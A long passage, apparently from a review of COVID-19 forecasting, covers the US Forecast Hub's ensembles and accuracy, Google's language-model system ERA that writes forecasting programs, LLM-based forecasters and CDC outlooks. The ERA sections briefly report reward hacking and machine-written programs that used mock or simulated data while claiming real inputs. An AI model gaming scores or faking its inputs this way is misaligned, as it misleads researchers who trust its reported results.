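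Friendship data is also easier to obtain than mobility data. Meta, Facebook's parent company, publishes the friendship index for free and updates it every year, while many of the mobility datasets that companies opened up during the pandemic are no longer accessible. But Wang and colleagues ran the comparison with and without friendship data on only ten weekly forecasts from a single wave, which spread across the whole country within weeks. The benefit could be larger or smaller in an epidemic that moves slowly from state to state.

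## The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub: four years of forecasts against the reported curves

Google's team, like the team behind the friendship model, chose the dates and rival models for its own comparisons. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub did not let modellers make those choices. From April 2020 it collected forecasts from anyone who wanted to submit them, in one format and before anyone knew the outcome. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to Cramer and colleagues. The archive is among the best evidence of how well people could predict the American epidemic.

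### A weekly deadline and a fixed format

According to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, universities, companies, government agencies and a few individuals submitted their forecasts by Monday each week. The Hub's staff combined them by Tuesday, and CDC reviewed the result and posted it on its website on Thursday morning.

Teams predicted the number of deaths and cases in each of the next four weeks, and the number of hospital admissions on each of the next 28 days. They gave 23 quantiles for each prediction of deaths or admissions. If a team's 0.9 quantile for Ohio is 300 deaths, the team thinks there is a 90% chance of 300 deaths or fewer. Four weeks of death forecasts for the 50 states came to 4,600 numbers. Case forecasts required only seven quantiles, probably because teams also made them for more than 3,000 counties.

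The Hub asked for forecasts, not scenarios, and scored all the models as forecasts. But most models relied on specific assumptions about policy and behaviour, often that current restrictions would stay in place.

### From a mean to a median

The Hub built its ensemble one quantile at a time. If $q_k^m$ is the value that model $m$ gives for quantile $k$, for a certain place and week, the ensemble's value is

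$$q_k^{\text{ens}}=\text{median}\big(q_k^1,\,q_k^2,\,\dots,\,q_k^M\big)$$

Until July 2020 the Hub combined the models' forecasts using the mean instead of the median. Suppose five models put the upper limit for a state's weekly deaths at 90, 100, 105, 120 and 5,000. The mean is 1,083, which is too high to be useful, and the median is 105.

*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) traces outliers like this in real forecasts to software errors, wrong assumptions and models that did not account for faulty data. In February 2021, Ohio's data contained a large spike of deaths that had occurred in earlier weeks. Some forecasts made from these data were several orders of magnitude larger than others.

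Ray and colleagues found that the mean and the median scored about the same in most weeks, but that the mean occasionally failed badly. Using the median therefore protected against those failures with little loss in typical score. However, its quantiles tended to be lower than those of the mean, which worsened the calibration of case forecasts because they were already too low on the whole.

### Weights from past performance

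A plain median gives a poor model the same vote as a good one. Ray and colleagues tested whether the Hub could do better by training the ensemble, which here means choosing and weighting models by their recent record. They took the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave model $m$ the weight

$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}}$$

where $r_m$ is the model's relative WIS, its weighted interval score compared with that of the baseline. The number $\theta$ sets how much past performance counts. Each week the team used the value of $\theta$ that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks. With three models whose relative WIS is 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2, a $\theta$ of 0 gives each a third of the weight. A $\theta$ of 5 gives them 71%, 26% and 4%.

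In trials until April 2021, training improved the forecasts of both deaths and cases. The team then settled on its methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Training still improved the death forecasts but made the case forecasts much worse.

For deaths, a few models were consistently accurate from month to month, so past accuracy was a useful guide to future accuracy. For cases, the trained ensemble had relied on the model LNQ-ens1 until its submissions ended in June 2021. Much of the weight then went to Karlen-pypm, from a group at the University of Victoria in Canada. In July, only this model predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. A few weeks later it ranked last, still predicting growth as the wave began to wane. The trained ensemble gave it more weight just as its forecasts began to fail. Much the same happened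 with a different model in the Omicron wave.

From November 2021 the Hub used trained weights for deaths and kept the plain median for cases and admissions.

### The record for deaths

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 79 weeks of death forecasts, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The forecasts covered 55 places: the 50 states, the District of Columbia, three territories and the country as a whole. The researchers compared the ensemble with 27 individual models, including the naive baseline. Of the other 26 models, 17 beat the baseline.

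The ensemble had the best score, with a relative WIS of 0.61, which means 39% less error than the baseline. Its 95% intervals contained the reported number 90% of the time, and its 50% intervals did so 53% of the time. No individual model came as close to the intended coverage at both levels. IHME's model, which by then included transmission, also beat the baseline, with a relative WIS of 0.79. But it was still overconfident, as its first forecasts had been, with 95% intervals that contained the reported number only 59% of the time.

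The ensemble was the best forecast less often than any other model, as one would expect of a median, which always lies in the middle. But it was the only model to rank in the better half for more than three-quarters of its predictions, and it beat the baseline in every location. A health department can't know which model will be best next week, so this consistency is more useful than an occasional excellent forecast.

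Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they went. Across the teams, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week.

The baseline worsened even faster, its average WIS rising from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four, so 11 models beat it one week ahead and 19 beat it four weeks ahead. The Hub's leaders, Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), found the same pattern in the ensemble, whose relative WIS for deaths was 0.67 one week ahead and 0.53 four weeks ahead. Last week's deaths are a good guide to this week's, which leaves little room to improve on the baseline. Over a month, deaths can change a great deal, and recent case reports already give some idea of the direction.

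These averages include many quiet weeks. Cramer and colleagues found that, within individual waves, models generally predicted too few deaths while the numbers were rising and too many while they were falling. In North Dakota's wave of late 2020 and Florida's Delta wave, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained it at least 95% of the time, but only because they were very wide.

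### The record for cases

Case forecasts were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts that 24 teams submitted between August 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline at state level, and 11 beat it nationally. Most did worse in small counties than in large ones, although local forecasts would be the most useful.

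Overconfidence was a large part of the problem. No model's 50% intervals contained the outcome more than 36% of the time at any geographic level, and one team's 95% intervals contained it only 23% of the time. The baseline, which predicts no change, beat most teams even when cases were rising or falling, and Lopez and colleagues attribute this to its wider intervals.

The ensemble did better than the baseline on average, but it was least reliable when forecasts mattered most. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the share of reported numbers inside its 95% intervals fell below 50%. At the start of the winter wave in November 2020, more than half of the states and territories reported numbers outside even the one-week-ahead interval.

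The last forecasts that CDC posted, in December 2021, had the worst scores of the period. Omicron was spreading, and in most places the reported number was outside the forecast interval at every horizon.

One bad week is weaker evidence than it looks, because epidemics in different states rise and fall together, so 30 misses may have a single cause. But bad luck is unlikely to explain the low coverage because, as Reich and colleagues point out, it persisted for several weeks in a row and in more than one wave.

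Lopez and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts got the direction of change right. They counted a forecast as rising if it gave at least a 75% chance that cases would go up. Such forecasts were most common for weeks at the peak of a wave, when growth was ending. Teams also often predicted a further decline when cases had already reached their lowest point.

### Why forecasts missed the turning points

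The simplest cause is extrapolation. Suppose a state reports 10,000 cases in a week and cases have been growing by 40% a week. A model that continues the trend predicts about 38,400 cases four weeks later. If cases instead grow for one more week and then fall by 20% a week, the actual number will be about 7,200, less than a fifth of the forecast. The baseline's forecast of 10,000 would be much closer. At the start of the wave, the same model would have missed the growth because there was no upward trend to continue.

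Ray and colleagues found that the case models with the best recent scores often did little more than this. Case counts gave death forecasters an advance signal, but no equally good signal exists for cases. Reich and colleagues tested digital data streams as a possible signal and found that they modestly improved case forecasts when cases were stable, but often stopped helping when cases rose quickly.

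Behaviour is harder to predict than a trend. People go out less when they hear that hospitals are filling up, and governments close and reopen businesses. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*, conclude that such policy changes make model forecasts less accurate. *MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC* argues that a forecast can also change the outcome, because a dire prediction can frighten people into changing their behaviour, which brings the numbers down.

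Modellers could build changes in behaviour into their forecasts, but this helps only if they predict the changes correctly. Only three of the case models assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period, and only one of those, from Columbia University, beat the baseline both for states and for the country.

Within weeks, new variants changed how fast the virus spread. The Karlen-pypm model used data on the variants in circulation, and Reich and colleagues think this is part of the reason it predicted upswings fairly well. But it then often greatly overestimated cases near the peak, which suggests that variant data can help forecasters predict a wave without helping them predict when it will end.

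Revisions to the data seem to have mattered less for case forecasts than one might expect. When Lopez and colleagues excluded every week whose count was later revised, their results were essentially the same. But even an unrevised count reflects infections from a week or more earlier, so a turning point has already passed by the time it appears in the reports.

Cramer and colleagues warn that judging forecasters only by turning points would reward a model that predicts a dramatic change every week. Such a model would be right at every turning point but wrong nearly all the rest of the time. Evaluating the whole period is fairer, and most models' case forecasts did worse than the baseline on that test too.

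### Hospital admissions

Admissions forecasts are the most useful of the three for planning beds, and their performance fell between that of the death and case forecasts. The Hub began publishing an ensemble forecast of admissions in December 2020. By September 2021, its 95% intervals had contained slightly more than 95% of the outcomes one to four days ahead. Coverage fell at longer horizons, and Reich and colleagues found long periods in which it was below 50%. On average, the ensemble was more accurate than the baseline at every horizon, but its advantage shrank as the horizon lengthened, and it was less accurate than the baseline in several weeks of the Delta wave.

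The Hub's leaders responded by shortening the official forecasts. From 27 September 2021 they published forecasts of admissions only up to 14 days ahead and cases only one week ahead, while deaths stayed at four weeks. Their rule of thumb was that a forecast's 95% intervals must not contain the outcome less than half the time for more than three consecutive weeks. They acknowledged choosing this lenient rule after looking at the results. Two weeks is enough time for a hospital to postpone operations and rearrange shifts, but not to hire and train staff.

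*Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* found that combining models was also the most consistent method for individual hospitals in England, and that assuming no change was rarely better than including a trend. Local case counts only sometimes improved the admissions forecasts, partly because using them requires a good forecast of cases.

### Neural networks, equations and trends

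The Hub's entries included almost every kind of model. The best-known neural network was DeepCOVID, from the Georgia Institute of Technology. The table compares its death forecasts with some others from the evaluation by Cramer and colleagues. The point error is the error of a model's single best guess, and both it and the WIS are shown relative to the baseline.

| Model | Approach | Relative WIS | Relative point error | 95% coverage | 50% coverage |
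|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Combination of all eligible models | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Compartmental | 0.63 | 0.67 | 93% | 56% |
| Karlen-pypm | Transmission equations | 0.64 | 0.70 | 86% | 47% |
| DeepCOVID | Neural network | 0.75 | 0.82 | 84% | 41% |
| JHU_CSSE-DECOM | Machine learning | 0.75 | 0.80 | 80% | 35% |
| GLEAM | Compartmental, with travel | 0.77 | 0.78 | 71% | 37% |
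| BPagano-RtDriven | Compartmental | 0.77 | 0.80 | 72% | 36% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical time series | 0.78 | 0.80 | 77% | 42% |
| DeepGLEAM | GLEAM corrected by a neural network | 0.83 | 0.78 | 91% | 70% |
| Baseline | Latest count repeated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| UMich-RidgeTfReg | Regression | 1.18 | 1.08 | 63% | 34% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Compartmental | 1.37 | 1.21 | 31% | 9% |

DeepCOVID was one of only four models, including the ensemble, that beat the baseline at both one and four weeks ahead in at least three of the four phases of the pandemic. But two models built on transmission equations were clearly better. DeepCOVID also had a slightly better WIS than BPagano-RtDriven, a compartmental model, but only because its intervals were more realistic. Its point forecasts were slightly less accurate.

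The compartmental models range from nearly the best score to one of the worst, so knowing that a model is compartmental doesn't help much in predicting how well it will forecast. Extra data didn't guarantee success either, and three of the seven best individual models used no data beyond the reported cases, admissions and deaths.

The closest to a controlled comparison is between GLEAM and DeepGLEAM. GLEAM is a metapopulation model from the group that had studied the Wuhan travel ban. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *DeepGLEAM*, trained a neural network to correct GLEAM's errors and reported that this improved its performance. But in the Hub's evaluation, the two versions had the same point error. The corrected version had wider intervals, which brought its 95% coverage close to the target but made its 50% intervals far too wide, and its WIS was worse. The comparison isn't exact, because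 the two versions submitted forecasts for different numbers of weeks.

For cases, the best model did use machine learning. LNQ-ens1 combined a neural network with two LightGBM models, which make predictions from large numbers of small decision trees. Its team adjusted the weights of the three by hand each week. It was the only model whose 95% intervals contained the outcome at least 90% of the time for the country, the states and the counties alike. But the team submitted forecasts for only about two-thirds of the period and stopped before Delta, so the model wasn't tested on the two waves that other models forecast worst. Lopez and colleagues couldn't tell whether its success came from the algorithms, the data or the weekly adjustments.

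Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, sorted case models into types and compared their percentage errors four weeks ahead. About two-thirds of the models did worse than a forecast of no change, which agrees with the result of Lopez and colleagues. No type was best overall, but this finding is less informative because the sorting is doubtful. The ensemble group includes the Hub's naive baseline, and the epidemiological group includes Microsoft's DeepSTIA, which is described as a deep network.

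These evaluations cannot show which type of model forecasts best. The Hub collected teams' forecasts but only brief descriptions of their methods. Teams also differed in data, skill and the weeks they covered, and some changed their models while forecasting. To isolate the effect of adding a neural network, a team would have to run the same model with and without one on the same dates, and the Hub never collected such experiments.

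Neural networks need large datasets, which *Fine-grained forecasting of COVID-19 trends at the county level* (Song, Clemente and colleagues, 2025) describes as an obstacle in a changing pandemic. This disadvantage may be temporary. A newer approach is to train a general forecasting model on other data beforehand. One such model, *Chronos-2* (2026), was not trained on the epidemic in question and still beat the ensemble of a European respiratory forecasting hub at longer horizons.

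### Europe and the end of the original Hub

In 2021 the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control copied the US Hub's design to launch a hub for 32 countries, which took over most of the work of an earlier German and Polish hub. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues evaluated its first year in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (2023). The ensemble had a better relative WIS than 83% of the models that forecast cases and 91% of those that forecast deaths. These figures rank the ensemble against other models, so they don't show that it was accurate. As in the United States, case forecasts became less accurate at longer horizons, while the accuracy of death forecasts remained stable over four weeks.

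The European team had also started with a mean, and switched to a median in July 2021 after a few strange forecasts made the ensemble's intervals extremely wide. The choice between mean and median mattered more than any method of weighting the models. Both hubs had to make the same correction, which is good evidence for the median.

Schienle (2026) reports similar trouble with peaks in Germany in 2024–25. Many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early, for example in late January instead of mid-February for hospital admissions with severe respiratory infections. The forecasts were otherwise well calibrated, but they covered influenza, RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) and respiratory infections in general, with no separate forecasts for COVID-19.

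According to its timeline, the original US COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped building ensembles for cases in February 2023 and for deaths in March 2023. It stopped accepting forecasts of hospital admissions on 1 May 2024, at about the time mandatory hospital reporting lapsed. CDC's forecasting centre has since taken over with a new hub, which collects forecasts of admissions in the same 23 quantiles. Its leading individual models still use a mixture of methods. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* lists a classic time-series model, a machine-learning model built from decision trees and a model based on epidemic equations.

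### The claim that forecasting failed

In June 2020, when the Hub was two months old, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that the whole enterprise had failed. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, missing epidemiological features, group-think and selective reporting, among other things, as quoted in *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance*.

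This verdict was largely fair for the first months, as IHME's forecasts for New York show, but it doesn't fit the later record for deaths. The ensemble beat the baseline in every location, and its intervals were only slightly too narrow. The size of this success depends on the benchmark. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, found that no team beat a simple time-series benchmark for deaths one week ahead, though some did at three and four weeks.

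It is about right to say that case forecasts failed at the start of a wave, but too strong to say so of the quiet periods. Most models were less accurate than a forecast of no change, and even the ensemble gave little warning of the three surges that hospitals most needed to know about.

Some of the reasons that Ioannidis and colleagues gave have held up better than others. Wrong assumptions about behaviour were a serious problem. The lack of epidemiology in some models explains less, because time-series and machine-learning models without it often did as well as compartmental ones. The Hub addressed selective reporting by keeping forecasts in a public, dated archive, from which teams could not withdraw bad ones.

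Death forecasts were the most accurate but the least useful for planning beds, because the patients have already been in hospital by the time deaths rise. Case forecasts could have given the earliest warning, but they were the least reliable. The most practical forecast for a hospital was therefore admissions up to two weeks ahead, provided that managers also prepared for a new wave that might exceed the forecast's upper limit.

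## Forecasting programs written by AI, 2025 to 2026

People designed and coded the neural networks in the original Hub, which learned their weights from data. Google researchers have since used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do much of the design and coding. In their system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), the language model writes a forecasting program, the system scores it on past data, and the language model tries to improve it, thousands of times over. The finished program then makes the forecasts, and it can be a conventional statistical model with no machine learning.

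Google posted a first account of ERA in September 2025. *Nature* published the final paper, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, on 19 May 2026, as Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*. The paper covers six scientific problems, including forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions.

### Choosing which program to rewrite

A search starts with a prompt that describes the task, the data and the function the language model has to write. The prompt for COVID-19 includes a placeholder program that predicts the average of past values everywhere. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a better version in Python. ERA runs this version in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and calculates its WIS by comparing its forecasts with known admissions. ERA then picks one of the versions written so far and gives its code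 and score to the language model, which writes a new version from it.

Each COVID-19 search produced 2,000 versions. A version took 1.2 minutes to run on average, so running them all one after another would take about 40 hours.

The versions form a tree, because each one descends from the version that the language model was rewriting. ERA always picks the version $u$ with the highest value of

$$\text{RankScore}(u)+c\cdot\frac{1}{|T|}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}$$

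The first term is the version's rank by score, so it favours programs that forecast well. The second term favours programs that the language model has rarely rewritten. $V(u)$ counts the version and all its descendants, $|T|$ is the number of versions in the tree, and $N$ is the sum of $V$ over all of them. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term. The team set it to 1 after tuning it on data-science competitions.

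Suppose the tree has 100 versions, $N$ is 400, and the rank score runs from 0 for the worst version to 1 for the best. The second term is 0.2 divided by $1+V(u)$. If the best version has 18 descendants, its $V$ is 19 and its total is 1.01. A version with a rank score of 0.95 and no descendants has a total of 1.05, so the language model rewrites that one next. A version with a rank score of 0.5 and no descendants has a total of 0.6.

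This rule keeps the search from spending all its time on one program that has stopped improving. ERA never discards a version, so it can go back to an old one and revise it in a different way.

A simpler method is to ask the language model for many separate programs and keep the best. When the team compared the two methods on influenza forecasting with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tree search reached a WIS of 93.1 and the simpler method 106.6. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scores were 84.6 and 85.0, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. The choice of language model mattered about as much as the search, since GPT-5 scored 78.0 without tree search. But all these scores come from the weeks the team used to select programs, so they measure how well each method improves the score on those weeks. A program can fit them well and still forecast new weeks badly.

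### The 2024–25 season in retrospect

For the COVID-19 test, the team gave ERA only weekly hospital admissions since August 2020 and each state's population. The programs had to forecast admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three, using the Hub's 23 quantiles.

The team used a rolling six-week validation window. For the first forecasts, from 16 November 2024, ERA chose the program with the best WIS on the six forecast dates from 5 October to 9 November. The team then moved the window forward two weeks and ran a new search, and repeated this until the end of the season. The forecasts, which the team called Google Retrospective, therefore come from a series of programs.

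The programs had an average weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) of 26, compared with 29 for CDC's ensemble, and scored better than it in most states. They used very little data, so this looked like a considerable success.

### Fourteen strategies on three dates

The team also tried to improve on methods that other groups had submitted to CDC's hub. It gave ERA the short public descriptions of eight models. According to its description, UMass-ar6_pooled, for example, forecasts from the fourth roots of the last six weeks of admissions and uses the same weights for all states. ERA's versions scored better than the originals for six of the eight models.

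The language model then compared the code of two of these versions and explained how they differed. ERA used this to search for a program that combined the strengths of both. Of 26 such hybrids, 11 outperformed both of the versions they combined. The team took further ideas from two other Google AI tools, Deep Research and AI co-scientist.

Fourteen strategies beat CDC's ensemble. Ten were hybrids, two came from Deep Research, one came from AI co-scientist, and one was a version of an existing model. The models used especially often in the successful hybrids were UMass-ar6_pooled, which extends recent trends, and CMU-climate_baseline, which uses admissions from the same time of year in the past. One hybrid combined UMass-ar6_pooled with CEPH-Rtrend_covid, which estimates the reproduction number from admissions. Another added seasonal averages to UMass-gbqr, a machine-learning model made of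 decision trees, so that the trees only had to predict short-term departures from the usual pattern.

These 14 wins rest on only three forecast dates, 5, 12 and 19 April 2025. Google Retrospective, the winner over the season as a whole, lost to the ensemble on the same dates:

| Forecasts made in April 2025 | Average WIS |
|---|---|
| Best hybrid (CEPH-Rtrend_covid and CMU-climate_baseline) | 11.63 |
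| CDC ensemble | 12.85 |
| Google Retrospective | 14.39 |

A referee asked the team about this reversal, according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper. The referee pointed out that a forecast of a low, constant number with a narrow range can score very well at some stages of an epidemic. April 2025 may have been such a stage, since the ensemble's WIS was less than half its season average. After seeing plots of the forecasts, the referee thought the clearest advantage of ERA's programs was their narrower intervals, which still usually contained the outcome. However, narrow intervals are unsuitable at the start of a surge.

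Luck may also have contributed, because the team tried about 50 strategies and some would probably beat the ensemble on three neighbouring dates by chance. The best hybrid's result is less likely to be a fluke, because it had already come second among the strategies in the six weeks before the test.

A program can also do less than its strategy's name suggests. One idea from Deep Research was to combine genetic and wastewater data, but the experts who checked the code noted that the program used mock data requests. Another program was meant to use behavioural data but simulated them instead.

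### How much did revised data help?

ERA used the admissions figures as they stood on 1 May 2025 throughout, after revisions that the live teams had not seen. The paper acknowledges ignoring this difference, but also attributes the better scores to "superior predictive accuracy across diverse temporal regimes".

Bracher and Funk obtained the forecasts from Google and tested that explanation. They sorted the state-weeks by how much later revisions changed the last figure available to live forecasters. The table gives Google's relative WIS, with the ensemble as the reference.

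| Later change in the last available figure | Share of state-weeks | Google's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

Where the figures hardly changed, Google and the live teams had nearly the same information and tied. Google's advantage was largest where the live teams had the worst data. Nine of the 1,430 state-weeks account for 20% of the total difference in WIS. In those nine, the ensemble started from badly wrong figures and had a mean WIS of 189, compared with 88 for Google. The forecasts of 28 December 2024, when holiday reporting was unreliable, account for 28% of the difference.

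Bracher and Funk conclude that revised data explain almost all of the improvement. The table supports their conclusion, although the ratios don't fall steadily from row to row and the tie is based on a fifth of the state-weeks. They also repeated the test using the absolute size of the revisions and again found a tie where the figures barely changed. ERA therefore roughly matched the ensemble, and they still call that result impressive for programs written by a machine.

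The test's schedule may have given ERA another, smaller advantage. ERA used 9 November as one of the dates for choosing its 16 November program. A forecast made on 9 November ran through the week ending 30 November, so nobody could score its final week until December. If the team scored all four weeks of that forecast, as the published schedule indicates, it chose the program partly using admissions that happened after 16 November.

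### Could the language model have known the outcome?

The team ran the test after the season, so the language model's training text could have included reports about part of that winter. This is less of a problem for ERA than for a language model that makes forecasts itself, because ERA's forecasts come from running a program on past admissions. The language model would have had to write any knowledge of that winter into the code, for example by fixing the date of the peak. The team read the hybrids' code and found that it followed the intended methods, but that check would not reveal a subtler influence, such as a preference for methods that happened to suit that winter. Strategies from Deep Research carry an extra risk, because that tool can search the web and the team used it after the season ended.

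Bracher and Funk's results are some evidence that the language model had no information about how the season would go. If it had, Google's forecasts should have beaten the ensemble even where the figures were never revised, and they did not. But only forecasts submitted before the outcome can rule out that the model had such information.

### The live record since November 2025

Google began submitting weekly influenza forecasts to CDC in November 2025 and joined CDC's COVID-19 and RSV hubs soon afterwards. For these live forecasts, the team combined several machine-written programs into an ensemble rather than selecting a single program as before.

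By late April 2026, Google was at or near the top of the public leaderboards for COVID-19 and influenza, according to Google Research (2026). Nicholas Reich, the biostatistician who helped lead the original Hub, runs both leaderboards and is also a consultant on Google's project. He has little room to favour Google, because the forecasts and outcomes are public and the WIS is a fixed formula, but he still decides which scale and which weeks to use.

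Unlike the retrospective test, the leaderboards calculate the WIS on the logarithms of admissions. Suppose a model forecasts 120 admissions for a small state that has 100, and 1,200 for a large state that has 1,000. The large state's error counts ten times as much on the ordinary scale, but both errors are about 0.18 on the logarithmic scale. This keeps California and Texas from dominating the ranking, but the leading model may not have the smallest error in the number of patients nationwide.

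In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report that the machine-written ensemble consistently matched or outperformed CDC's ensembles for COVID-19, influenza and RSV. Reich is one of the six authors. RSV was an especially useful test because there was little past data to learn from.

The team also ran retrospective experiments to find out which parts of the system mattered. Scoring the programs on a logarithmic scale during the search prevented reward hacking, in which a program gets a better score without doing the task better. Martinson and colleagues also added an automated judge to detect programs that follow the scientific theory they are supposed to use in name only.

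The live result is much stronger evidence than the retrospective one, since nobody knew the outcome or had access to revised data. It doesn't refute Bracher and Funk, who point out that Google had changed its method substantially and that models' relative performance varies a lot over time. For COVID-19, it also covers only one mild season, in which weekly admissions peaked at less than half the previous winter's rate, so the programs have not yet been tested live on a large COVID-19 surge.

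### CDC's influenza evaluation

Shamsi (2026) announced on 30 September, in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, that CDC had ranked Google's model first for influenza admissions in 2025–26. Shamsi helps lead Google's forecasting project, but the ranking comes from CDC, so it is more independent than the COVID-19 leaderboard.

CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) compared 39 models that had submitted at least 75% of the requested forecasts between November and May. CDC's own ensemble ranked seventh, whereas the original Hub's ensemble had beaten every individual model for COVID-19 deaths. CDC's ensemble was still a safe choice, because it was one of 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction.

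The ensemble again had trouble with rapid changes. Its 50% and 95% intervals missed both the rise in national admissions in late December and the fall in mid-January. It missed the rise when hospitals most needed a warning, as more than 40,000 people were admitted with influenza in the peak week, which ended on 27 December. A model can rank well over the whole season and still miss such changes, so Google's first place doesn't show that its model predicted the rise.

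Influenza usually peaks once a year, in winter, which gives a program a seasonal pattern to learn. COVID-19 has had summer waves as well, and new variants have changed its course within weeks. CDC warns that its COVID-19 ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes, and that single models can outperform an ensemble, especially one with few members. In mid-October 2026, the COVID-19 ensemble combined only 13 forecasts of hospital admissions.

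### Language models that forecast directly

A language model can also make the forecast itself. *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models*, by a team including Lauren Gardner of Johns Hopkins University, presents PandemicLLM, which treats forecasting as a problem of reasoning about text. The team and an AI designed the prompts together. The prompts can describe non-numerical information, such as a policy change, in words. The system converts the numbers in the recent epidemic curve into a form that the language model can process along with the text.

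A hypothetical prompt might say that a state has just ended its mask mandate, that a new variant accounts for a third of infections and that admissions have risen for two weeks. This approach is appealing because words can describe a situation that has never occurred before, while an ordinary statistical model has no input for a new variant until someone adds one. Gardner said in BioTechniques' *AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk* that finding out what drives surges and building that information into models is a pressing challenge. *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to hospital planning.

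A forecast made directly by a language model is harder to check than a program from ERA, which anyone can read and rerun on data from any date. The model's reasons are harder to inspect, and its training data may include information about the wave it is supposed to predict, even if the prompt leaves that information out.

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) combines the two approaches. A language model supplies the assumption about future behaviour that a compartmental model needs by estimating a contact matrix, a table of how much different groups of people meet each other. The compartmental model uses the matrix to project the next week, and the language model then adjusts the matrix in response to that projection. Repeating this four times gives a four-week forecast in which people can become more cautious as hospitals fill up.

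The study tested this on 13 weekly starting dates from September to December 2020, a period that included a wave and a second national lockdown. The baseline was the same epidemic model with the latest contact matrix from mobility data, kept fixed for all four weeks. The language model improved forecasts of hospital admissions, especially at longer horizons, where fixed contacts are least realistic.

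The prompts contained only information from before each forecast date, but the language model's training data almost certainly included accounts of the 2020 lockdowns. Its estimates of contacts were least accurate when an unannounced policy change lay ahead. A model relying only on memorized events should have predicted those changes, which suggests that memorization doesn't explain the whole improvement. A live test would be more convincing.

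### CDC's outlook for the winter of 2025–26

CDC also publishes an outlook for the whole winter, months before the weekly forecasts can predict its peak. The August 2025 outlook for 2025–26 drew on expert judgement and scenario models. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* compares it with what happened. The rates are weekly hospital admissions per 100,000 people.

| Peak | Expected in August 2025 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
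|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, influenza and RSV combined | Within 20% of the previous season | 19.5 | 16.6 |
| COVID-19 | Within 20% of the previous season, or higher | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| RSV | Within 20% of the previous season | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The combined peak was 15% lower than the year before, so it was within the expected range. The COVID-19 peak was less than half as high as the year before, far below that range. CDC counts its RSV outlook as correct and describes the peak as about 20% lower, but the published rates show it was 23% lower.

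For COVID-19, the modellers had projected two scenarios, one with a new variant that partly escapes immunity and one without. No such variant had become common by early May 2026, so the second scenario's main assumption was correct and can't explain why that scenario overestimated the peak.

The scenarios were much more accurate about the timing of the peak. Their median date was 10 January 2026, and the peak came in the week ending 3 January. But the previous winter's peak had come in the week ending 4 January, so repeating that date would have been at least as accurate.

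CDC suggests several reasons for the low peak, including milder variants, lasting immunity and less testing or reporting. The summer wave of 2025 may also have left more people immune. It peaked in early September at 2.6 admissions per 100,000, higher than the winter peak that followed. CDC published its August outlook too early to take the full wave into account. In its December update, after the wave and only weeks before the winter peak, CDC still expected a COVID-19 peak similar to the previous winter's.

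A hospital that followed that advice would have reserved about twice as many COVID-19 beds as it needed, if its admissions matched the national pattern. Influenza patients would probably have filled many of the spare beds, because influenza admissions peaked one week earlier. The outlook was a reasonable guide to the total number of beds needed.

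## The Wuhan three-blood-test rule for predicting death

Doctors short of intensive care beds have to decide which patients need them most, and a forecast of future admissions doesn't help with that choice. One of the first models designed to help came from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan. Yan, Zhang and colleagues published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2020 as *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*. They used machine learning to pick three common blood measures, then reduced the model to three yes-or-no questions that a doctor could answer without a computer. They expected the model to help crowded hospitals "quickly prioritize patients", according to Asian Scientist's *These Three Biomarkers May Predict COVID-19 Death Risk*.

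The team reported that the rule was more than 90% accurate over ten days in advance. When other researchers applied it to patients in the Netherlands and France, its predictions were right less than half the time.

### How the program chose three measures

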